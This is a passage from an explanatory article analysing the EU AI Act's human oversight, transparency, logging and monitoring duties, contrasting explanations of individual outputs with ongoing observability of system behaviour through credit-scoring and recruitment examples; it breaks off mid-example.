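# Transparency and human oversight duties in AI regulation: do they require explanations of outputs or continuous insight into a system's behaviour?

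## What do "explanation" and "observability" mean, and which rules are in question?

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that a person follows what the system does and can correct, overrule or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires this for systems that can do serious harm, such as those that sort job applicants or score people for credit. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its oversight duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This leaves open what those people must be able to see.

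An overseer could see the reasons for a system's output. When a system advises a bank to refuse a loan, for example, the employee handling the case would be told which facts about the applicant led to that advice. Or an overseer could see how the system behaves over time, such as how many loans it has refused this week, whether that number changed after the last software update, and whether errors are increasing for one group of applicants. A bank can buy either of these without the other. Article 14 mentions both interpreting outputs and monitoring operation but does not fix how much of each an overseer needs, so it helps to define "explanation" and "observability" before reading the rules.

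### Observability

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call insight into a system's conduct observability. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) describes it as one of two properties that designers should build into automation from the start. Users must be able to see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process it is working on. The other property, directability, means that users can redirect the machine smoothly once they see a need to. Christoffersen and Woods were responding to a habit of blaming human error when people and machines failed together. In their view, many of these arrangements worked at all only because resourceful people made up for uncommunicative machines.

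Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) report in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* that airline pilots sometimes could not work out what their flight management system was doing, why, or what it would do next. For example, when ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automation compensates and keeps the plane level, so the crew notices nothing until the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then take over late or unprepared, with the aircraft already in difficulty. An explanation of any one correction might reveal the ice, but the crew has no reason to ask for one while the plane is flying level.

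Engineers usually respond with an alarm that sounds when a reading crosses a threshold. Klein and his co-authors criticised this approach because, in practice, a rigid threshold triggers the alarm either too early, which produces needless warnings, or too late, which leaves operators without a warning when they need one. This matters for the law because an alarm is probably the cheapest thing a company can install and call monitoring.

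Later writers drew the boundary elsewhere. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots that work alongside people, limits observability to a machine's status and its knowledge of the team, the task and the environment. It treats what the machine will do next separately, as predictability. It also warns against maximising either, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) treats predictability as a forward-looking extension of observability. Its definition of observability includes insight into the information sources and calculations behind a recommendation, so it begins to cover explanation as well.

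Observability is the degree to which a system's feedback lets a person understand what it is doing, how that is changing and what it may do next. For oversight, it makes sense to include what the system may do next, because an overseer who cannot anticipate its behaviour can only deal with the consequences. Reasons for a particular output can contribute to this understanding, but a person can have those reasons without any of this understanding, so the reasons need a separate name.

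Control theory and software engineering use "observability" differently. In control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term, a system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs. For a linear system, an algebraic test settles whether this is possible, and the definition doesn't involve a human observer. Software engineers borrowed the term for the ability to diagnose a program from the data it emits while running, such as logs, performance metrics and traces of messages between components. This data can also be shown to an overseer. But if a bank keeps complete logs that only its engineers can read, the loan officer who is supposed to oversee the system can't see what it is doing, even though it is observable in the engineers' sense.

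### Explaining one output

An output explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, usually given afterwards. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), an analysis of the draft AI Act, distinguishes explainability from interpretability. A system is interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow from input to output unaided. It is explainable if it also generates something in the form of an explanation. A short formula with five weights is interpretable to a statistician, but a layperson would need an explanation. Because the definition of explainability concerns form, a system can meet it with an explanation that is wrong.

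Suppose a bank's system estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.20. The average applicant scores 0.12. One applicant scores 0.31, so the bank refuses the loan.

A feature attribution divides the score among the facts that went into it. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It averages how much the score changes when each fact is supplied to the model, over every order in which the facts could be supplied. The contributions add up exactly to the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. Here they might be +0.11 for existing debt, +0.07 for two missed payments, +0.04 for a short time in the current job and −0.03 for savings, which raises the score from the average of 0.12 to this applicant's 0.31. LIME, another common method, generates many slightly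 altered copies of the applicant's data, scores them with the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. For applicants similar to this one, the formula might add about 0.08 to the score when debt takes up ten more percentage points of income.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision, without showing how much each factor counted. If debt had taken 33 per cent of the applicant's income instead of 48, the score would have been 0.19 and the bank would have lent. People find counterfactuals easy to use, but one refusal has many of them (less debt, or a longer time in the job combined with larger savings), and the tool's designer chooses which ones the applicant sees.

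A language model can also write out the reasons, for example that the bank declined the application mainly because debt repayments take nearly half of the applicant's income and two payments were late last year. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read but the least closely tied to the calculation. Unlike SHAP's numbers, which must add up to the score, the written explanation is a further model output with no comparable constraint, and it may leave out the factor that decided the outcome.

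All of these are post-hoc explanations, which a tool infers after the decision is made. Gyevnar and colleagues caution that such explanations may distort the causes inside the model, and that different methods applied to the same data can give very different explanations. If the bank had used a simple points table, the explanation could have come directly from the calculation, though Gyevnar and colleagues note that such simplicity usually reduces accuracy.

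Even a faithful explanation of a single decision may not reveal a fault in the system. Suppose a data supplier changes its format, and the bank's system begins to read every job of less than a year as no job. Over a month, refusals among people who recently changed jobs rise from 20 to 35 per cent. Each explanation correctly lists employment as a factor and looks plausible to the officer who reads it. A chart of refusals by length of employment would reveal the fault quickly, but it would not tell an applicant why the bank refused them. The bank could also use the SHAP values that explain single refusals for monitoring, because weekly averages would show a jump in the contribution of employment.

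### Four questions to ask of any duty

So the technique does not settle what kind of duty a company is meeting. It is more useful to ask what the duty requires someone to show (one output, or behaviour over time), to whom, when (before, during or after use), and who must then act on it. Johnson and colleagues put similar questions to designers: what information needs sharing, by whom and with whom, and when it is relevant. On timing, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise treats oversight as something that organisations can arrange at different stages of a system's life. A legal duty needs the question about action as well, because information that nobody has to use may protect nobody. At the bank, the answers could look like this:

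| What the bank or its supplier produces | What it shows | To whom | When | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manual listing the applicants on whom the system is unreliable | Expected behaviour | The bank | Before use | The bank, in deciding where to use the system |
| SHAP values beside the score | One output | The loan officer | During use | The loan officer |
| An alert that refusals have risen sharply | Behaviour over time | A supervisor | During use | The supervisor, who can suspend the system |
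| A letter giving reasons | One output | The applicant | After the decision | The applicant, who can contest it |
| A quarterly analysis of errors | Behaviour over time | The developer | After a period of use | The developer, who can correct the model |

The loan officer and the applicant might receive the same SHAP values but need them for different purposes. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives its user good reasons to accept an output, from an accountable one, which lets people assign blame when the output is wrong.

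Real arrangements also combine the rows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for describing oversight, includes an example from air traffic control. Software compares predictions with the actual movements of aircraft, which it receives from radar and data links, and warns of possible collisions by colour, flashing lights or sound. Supervisors have a separate dashboard that shows the load on each sector of airspace, and they can merge or split sectors in response. These tools take over part of the monitoring, but they also produce alerts that need explaining, because someone has to understand why a particular alert went off and whether it is false.

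### The AI Act's high-risk rules and their dates

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or performs a safety function in one, and an outside body must assess the product. A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class under certain conditions if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its developer must document its own assessment before release.

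The Act divides duties between a provider and a deployer, which the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the developer and the user. In the loan case, the provider is the company that built the scoring system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, and the employee it assigns to oversight is the overseer. A bank that builds its own system holds both roles. The division matters because the overseer works for the deployer, but much of what the overseer could see depends on what the provider built.

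Providers will rely heavily on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the company complies with the requirements the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard must show in some other way that it meets the Act's much more general wording. Most providers are therefore likely to build in whatever explanation or monitoring the standards require.

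Those standards are late. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties because of this delay, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* gives the original start dates as 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in late July 2026, moved these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. As of December 2026, no provider or deployer has yet had to comply with these duties, so "practice" under them means preparation, official guidance and draft standards.

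If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as the design stays unchanged. A credit-scoring system first sold in November 2027 could run for years without being subject to the oversight rules, until its design changes significantly. Orrick gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

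Article 50 of the Act sets transparency duties that already apply and are easy to confuse with the rest. It requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot or when an image or recording is a deepfake. The article is in a separate chapter from the high-risk rules and has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL has reminded its members. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before that day had until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content. Disclosing that AI is involved does not give an overseer the reasons for an output or a view of how the system behaves. A bank's chatbot can meet the disclosure duty by announcing that it is a chatbot, even if the bank's staff can see nothing of the scoring system behind it.

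## What must a high-risk AI system let its overseers see?

Two articles of the AI Act govern what the overseer of a high-risk system can see. Article 13 covers the information a provider gives a deployer, and Article 14 what the provider's design must allow an overseer to do. The July 2026 amendments left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

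The two articles mostly use verbs such as "interpret", "monitor" and "override", so a provider has to infer what an overseer must see from what those tasks require. Neither article uses the word "observability", and "explain" appears only once, in an item that applies only "where applicable".

### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13(1), as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The transparency of the operation is therefore judged by what the deployer can do with the output. A bank would seem to meet this test if it knows that a score of 0.31 means an estimated 31 per cent chance of default, and knows for which applicants the estimate is too unreliable to use. The wording doesn't settle whether the bank also needs the reasons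 behind that particular score.

Article 13(1) also requires a type and degree of transparency that lets the provider and the deployer meet their other obligations. Article 26, for example, requires the deployer to monitor the system in use. If a provider makes every score easy to read but gives the bank no way to track the system from month to month, it would struggle to show that its transparency is sufficient.

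The provider must also supply instructions for use. These always have to cover:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that the deployer can expect, with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- circumstances of use that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, and the maintenance and updates it needs;
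- the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

The instructions must include other items only under certain conditions. "Where applicable", they must describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, and give deployers information that enables them to interpret that output. "When appropriate", they must cover the system's performance on particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. "Where relevant", they must describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

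Conditions such as "where applicable" limit the duty to provide much of the information an overseer would want. They are also in tension with Article 13(1), which makes interpretation the purpose of transparency without any such condition. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two is to read "where applicable" as excusing a provider only when the output can be understood without further information.

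The conditional items would have helped in the earlier example of the misread job histories. A specification of the input data would have let the bank notice that the data supplier's files no longer matched it. The bank could also have compared its refusals of people who had recently changed jobs with the provider's figures for that group. But the provider writes the instructions before the fault occurs, so they can help a bank recognise the fault but can't show that it has occurred.

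### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(1) requires, in general terms, that high-risk AI systems allow effective oversight, including through appropriate interface tools. Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers. In each case, the overseer both receives the information and acts on it. The abilities differ in what the overseer has to see and when.

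| Point of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What this requires the overseer to see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand capacities and limitations; monitor operation | Expected behaviour, then actual behaviour over time | Before and during use |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The overseer's own reliance on the system | During use |
| (c) | Correctly interpret the output | One output | During use |
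| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | One output and its context | Before the output takes effect, or while reversal is still possible |
| (e) | Intervene in the operation or stop the system safely | Current behaviour, often across many outputs | During use, early enough to halt safely |

Point (a) requires two kinds of knowledge. An overseer can learn the system's capacities and limitations from a manual or training course before the system is used, but needs live information to monitor its operation and to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Both are necessary because an overseer can't recognise unexpected performance without knowing what to expect. Suppose the instructions give an expected default rate of 4 per cent among approved borrowers, and the bank's own figures show 9 per cent. An overseer who has both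 numbers can see that something is wrong. With loans, however, the bank learns the actual default rate late, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Article 14(4)(a) is the closest the Act comes to requiring observability. It covers what the system is doing and, through anomalies, how that is changing. It covers what the system may do next only indirectly, through the system's known capacities and limitations. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Human Oversight* nevertheless lists the overseer's ability to observe and monitor the system as the first obligation under Article 14, and connects almost all of its recommended practices to it. The guide gives warnings in a dashboard as an example. A dashboard with one alarm might satisfy a lenient reading of point (a), but if the alarm sounds too late to be useful, it is hard to say that anyone can "duly monitor"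 the system with it.

Even with good monitoring, a person has to decide what counts as an anomaly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a recruitment system whose provider treats selection as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's threshold, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer may still judge the selection fair. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider's threshold doesn't bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead.

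Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret an individual output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Because the interpretation must be correct, showing loan officers SHAP values isn't enough if they misread them. For example, a value of +0.11 for existing debt applies only to the applicant being assessed, so an officer who thinks it means that debt raises anyone's risk by 11 percentage points has misinterpreted the output. "Available" is less clear. It could refer to the tools that come with the system or to those that exist in the field. The narrower meaning would favour a provider that supplies none.

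Points (d) and (e) describe powers to act and don't mention information. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an interdisciplinary analysis, connects these points with an overseer's causal power over the system, but argues that effective oversight also needs "epistemic access", which allows the overseer to make informed decisions. Without this access, a person may have a working override but not know when to use it.

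*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), examines oversight in practice and does not offer a legal interpretation. One of its examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The pilots had limited insight into the software and inadequate training, and in emergencies they hesitated or struggled to override it. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

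How early an overseer must see a problem depends on what the output does. The EDPS regards the period before an output takes effect as the critical time to intervene. Point (d) also mentions reversing an output, which works for a loan refusal that the bank can withdraw the next day but not for a drug that a patient has already received. Point (e) usually requires a view of many outputs, because an overseer can override a single strange refusal but has reason to stop the system after a run of them. A bank might well assign overriding refusals and stopping the system to different people. Article 14(4) refers to "natural persons" in the plural and doesn't appear to require each of them to have all five abilities.

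### How far the qualifiers weaken the duty

Article 14 covers the provider's design of the system, but it lets the provider leave part of the work to the deployer. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider can build oversight measures into the system when technically feasible, identify measures appropriate for the deployer to implement, or do both. For example, the company that sells a credit-scoring system could include a weekly chart of refusals by length of employment, or instruct the bank to produce one. Instructing the bank costs the provider less, but the instruction would be useless if the bank couldn't extract the data from the system.

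In either case the provider has to identify the measures before the system reaches the market. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble, says people should be able to oversee a system's functioning and ensure that its impacts "are addressed over the system's lifecycle". A recital guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty, but this one makes it harder to argue that explanations of single outputs are all an overseer could need.

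Three qualifiers limit what the provider owes. Overseers must be "enabled" to do the five things, so the provider must make oversight possible but need not guarantee that the deployer's staff will do it well. They must be enabled "as appropriate and proportionate", which applies to all five, including monitoring. Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

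The most natural reading is that these qualifiers let the provider choose the means and their intensity for each ability, and drop an ability only where the system's overseers would have no use for it. A provider could argue that point (a) doesn't apply to a system that only advises a loan officer, because live monitoring would be disproportionate. That argument looks weak if the system scores thousands of people, since a fault like the misread job histories may not show in any one file. "Commensurate" can also raise the requirement. A system that acts with little human involvement, or in a setting where mistakes are dangerous, needs stronger oversight measures than one that sorts applications for a person to read. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) has no qualifier, so it would be odd if "as appropriate" in paragraph 4 allowed a provider to sell a system that nobody could effectively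 oversee.

The provider also partly sets the limits of this duty. Oversight must address the risks that arise when a system is used for its "intended purpose" or under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that describes its product narrowly has fewer situations to design for, although it must still consider misuse that results from ordinary human behaviour.

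For AI in regulated products, Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those on transparency (Article 13) and oversight (Article 14), where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to another group of products, which includes motor vehicles and aircraft.

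### Approving each decision or supervising the system

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "human in the loop", a phrase often used for any arrangement of this kind, covers two different positions. They distinguish the two by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

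The officer is in the loop if the bank's system cannot send a refusal until the officer approves it, even if the approval is routine. The officer is on the loop if refusals go out unless the officer vetoes them within an hour. These arrangements are neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation, but Baum and Laux see the person's role in each as different in kind.

Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act should be "on the loop", meaning that a person can step in without approving every decision. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and able to monitor operations consciously and intervene if necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. An officer who must click "approve" on every refusal and does so without thinking is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. They contrast Article 14 with Article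 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, whose wording about decisions "based solely on automated processing" naturally suggests a requirement for a person in the loop.

An officer who has to approve each refusal will at least open each file, and might manage with the file and an explanation of the score. An officer who supervises from outside sees few files, and so needs monitoring to show when and where to look, whether the officer watches the trends or an automatic check raises an alert.

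An overseer who watches in real time, or reviews a batch of decisions before the bank sends them, can change those decisions, while one who reads the logs once a week can change only later ones. Overseers can also set limits in advance and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too quickly for the driver to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

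Article 14 fits this reading only partly. Point (b) singles out systems that provide information or recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", so the legislators evidently expected some overseers to make the decisions themselves. Baum and Laux don't present their scheme as an interpretation of the Act's terms. They accept that one person may be both decision-maker and overseer, but treat this as a design problem because someone who is part of a process may lack the distance to judge it. One remedy is to have another person, at a different level of the organisation, review patterns across many decisions. Another is for the interface to show an officer where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

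Overseers may also lack information that is independent of the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has learned to recognise danger the way the system does. The clinician can still override an alert, but the system has helped to form the judgement behind that decision. The loan officer has a simpler version of the problem. If the officer's screen shows only the data that the system has read, including the misread employment history, nothing on it will contradict the score.

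A bank cannot avoid these duties by having an officer make the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

In one case, the Act requires people to check the system's output and prescribes how. Under Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule concerns a single output and doesn't specify what the two people must be shown, so both might rely on the same blurred image. It also has a wide exception, because EU or national law can waive the need for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and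 asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

### What a duty to remain aware can demand

Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify and simply add a paragraph on over-reliance to the manual.

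Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warning made anyone more aware cannot know whether it worked. The wording also supports them, since a person who read a warning during training two years ago has hardly been enabled to "remain" aware. They cite measures that US researchers have suggested against implicit bias in courts, such as building reminders into the work interface, slowing the pace of decisions and recording decisions to reveal patterns. Monitoring could therefore also cover the overseer's own behaviour. At the bank, it might show an officer that they had accepted 99 per cent of the system's refusals last month, spending an average of twenty seconds on each.

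Laux and Ruschemeier go further, arguing that if awareness proves insufficient, providers and deployers must take proportionate measures to reduce the bias itself. This is harder to derive from the text because point (b) mentions only awareness and, as they acknowledge, a lighter workload may reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it. Their stronger argument is that the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) requires such measures even if point (b) does not.

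Article 14 also mentions automation bias only in the provider's obligations, although the provider has less control over it than the deployer. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers and support them. Laux and Ruschemeier think it could plausibly be read to include a matching duty on automation bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes.

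Enforcement would be difficult in either case. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves bias, because the officer might have made the same mistake unaided. There is also often no agreed correct answer against which to measure the decision, as the recruitment example showed. Restaging the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told about the bias or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. The records a system keeps may therefore determine whether anyone can prove a breach.

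A provider worried about liability might overcorrect by designing a system that constantly casts doubt on its own outputs. Overseers would then reject good advice, which would harm the deployer and perhaps the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They describe testing each oversight arrangement empirically as a possible "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will prescribe anything so expensive and suggest an expert-approved checklist as an alternative. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar choice between simple checklists and costly empirical tests. A checklist could confirm that a bank's officers have a dashboard and a stop button, but it would take a test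 to find out whether they notice mistaken refusals.

### Oversight as a substitute for other safeguards

All of this assumes that a well-informed person can catch the system's errors. Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law at Leiden University, is more cautious in a 2026 commentary chapter on Article 14. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she organises the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. Comprehension covers much of points (a) and (c), but better information may not be enough if the overseer lacks authority or works in an unsuitable environment. The EDPS gives the example of England's exam regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no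 power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Fink also warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to relax other safeguards. In Fink's view, people are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but they are better at giving those affected a hearing, which is itself a procedural protection. A civil servant who is formally accountable for a decision but lacks the time or understanding to influence it has been set up to fail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which discusses Fink's analysis, uses the term "liability sponge" for an overseer who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

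Article 14(2) offers some protection against this. It directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. A provider therefore can't defend a carelessly built model by pointing to the loan officer who was supposed to catch its mistakes. But it also leaves overseers with the risks that the provider's engineers couldn't remove, some of which will be the hardest to see.

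## What must be monitored while the system runs, and by whom?

Some risks that a provider's engineers can't remove become visible only when the system is in use. Four articles of the AI Act deal with that period. The provider must build automatic logging into the system (Article 12), track its performance after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73). The deployer must monitor the system and keep its logs (Article 26).

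These articles concern events, operation, performance and harm, and none requires anyone to explain an individual output. They include a duty to follow a system's behaviour over time, but the Act describes it in very little detail.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Time limit in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build a system that can record events automatically | None; logging must be possible over the system's lifetime |
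| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor operation; suspend use if a risk appears; report serious incidents | None for monitoring; "without undue delay" for risks; "immediately" for incidents |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance | None; the duty lasts for the system's lifetime |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | 15, 10 or 2 days after awareness |

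Post-market monitoring is probably not yet compulsory in the European Union. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed Articles 12 and 26 but not Articles 72 (post-market monitoring) and 73 (incident reporting), and the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, has passed. But Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers both duties.

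### What the system must record

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the logging duty in full. High-risk systems must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events, and the logs must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose;
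- helping the provider with post-market monitoring;
- letting the deployer monitor the system's operation.

All three concern the system's behaviour over time. None of them involves explaining a rejection to a job applicant, although the same log might help with that.

The provider decides which events are relevant, except for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must at least cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list leaves out searches that found no match, so the minimum log cannot be used to estimate how often the system fails to recognise someone. It also identifies who checked a match, but does not record what they looked at or how long they took.

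*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises the usual approach to logging on similar grounds. Logs typically cover inputs, outputs, time stamps, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody really exercises. The paper concludes that such logs are insufficient for conformity where people and AI share high-risk work. This conclusion is hard to derive from Article 12, which refers to the traceability of the system's functioning and mentions human checkers only in the biometric case. Logging what people do with the outputs is still good advice, because an employer whose log contains the system's recommendations but not what recruiters did with them can't tell whether anyone ever overrules the system. Providers may also have less freedom to choose which events to log, since VDE's *EU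 AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German engineering association, lists events for deployer monitoring among the topics of the draft European logging standard.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets a parallel rule for logs that the provider controls, for example when the software runs on the provider's servers. An employer that recruits graduates once a year and keeps its logs for only six months will have deleted last year's logs before it can compare the two rounds. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose arguably obliges that employer to keep them longer.

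Article 12 requires the ability to record, and Article 26(6) requires storage. Neither obliges anyone to read the logs.

### What the deployer must watch

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and alert the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market.

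The duty to suspend depends on monitoring, because a deployer that never monitors its system will seldom have "reason to consider" that anything is wrong. A court might refuse to let a deployer benefit from its own neglect, but it would first have to decide how much monitoring the deployer was required to do.

Article 26(5) treats a financial institution, such as the bank in the earlier examples, as having met the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the duties to suspend and report still seem to apply. An ordinary employer that uses AI to screen CVs has no such alternative, so recruitment shows more clearly what the article requires.

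Article 3 of the Act defines "post-market monitoring system" but not "monitor". Article 26 sets no monitoring interval, names no metric and doesn't specify whether a person must watch the system live. The list of what the instructions must contain, as reproduced by the European Commission, doesn't settle these points either, and it mentions frequency only for maintenance.

The Act probably doesn't require anyone to watch the system live. The monitoring duty falls on the deployer as an organisation, and Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. An automatic check that alerts a recruiter would seem to be enough, as long as someone must respond to the alert. This arrangement also fits Article 14(4)(a), which requires that overseers be able to detect and address anomalies.

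Checks must be frequent enough to meet the duty to suspend. A yearly audit would hardly allow action "without undue delay" on a system that rejects people every week. A sensible interval depends on how fast the harm builds up and whether it can be undone. An employer that sends out rejections every Friday, for example, should check the figures each week before sending them.

### When the instructions are thin

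The phrase "on the basis of the instructions for use" has two plausible readings. It could mean that an employer only has to carry out the checks in the manual. Or it could mean that the employer must monitor the system's operation whatever the manual says, and use the manual to judge whether what it sees is normal. With a good manual, the two readings lead to much the same work. But if the only relevant line is "Users should monitor performance regularly", the first reading leaves the employer with almost nothing to do.

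The yardstick reading fits the article better. Deployers must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, which they would hardly need to work through a checklist. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer's other legal obligations intact, so the employer remains answerable under equality law for whatever the manual omits. But the employer didn't build the system and may not know which behaviour is suspicious, so it could fairly object if a regulator penalised it for missing a fault the provider never mentioned.

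Instructions with too little detail could put the provider in breach. Article 13(2) requires them to be "complete", and Article 13(1) requires enough transparency for deployers to meet their own obligations, which include monitoring. But a regulator would usually establish a breach only after something had gone wrong, and until then the provider and the deployer might both leave the system unmonitored.

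Instructions that contain every compulsory item may still not help much with monitoring. They must always state the system's expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. However, an employer can't measure a screening system's accuracy from week to week, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job. The employer can easily count how many applicants from each group the system recommends, but the provider has to supply figures for particular groups only "when appropriate".

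A provider could write useful monitoring instructions in a few lines. It might tell employers to compare each group's recommendation rate every Monday with the rate over the previous three months, hold that week's rejections if a rate is unusually low, and send the provider the figures. Precise instructions would bring in data and protect the provider if an employer ignored them, but they would also commit it to a description of normal behaviour that a court could later use against it.

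Guidance from the European Commission may settle some of this, because the July 2026 amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. In May 2026, guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers were still to come, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

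### A fault that shows only in the count

Suppose an employer uses a system that reads CVs and recommends applicants for interview. It recommends 20 per cent of all applicants and the same share of those who took time off work to care for a relative. About 200 of these carers apply each week, and the employer identifies them from a separate questionnaire that the system doesn't read. The employer then redesigns its application form and removes the box for explaining career breaks. The system now treats the months of care as unexplained unemployment, and its recommendation rate for carers falls to 12 per cent.

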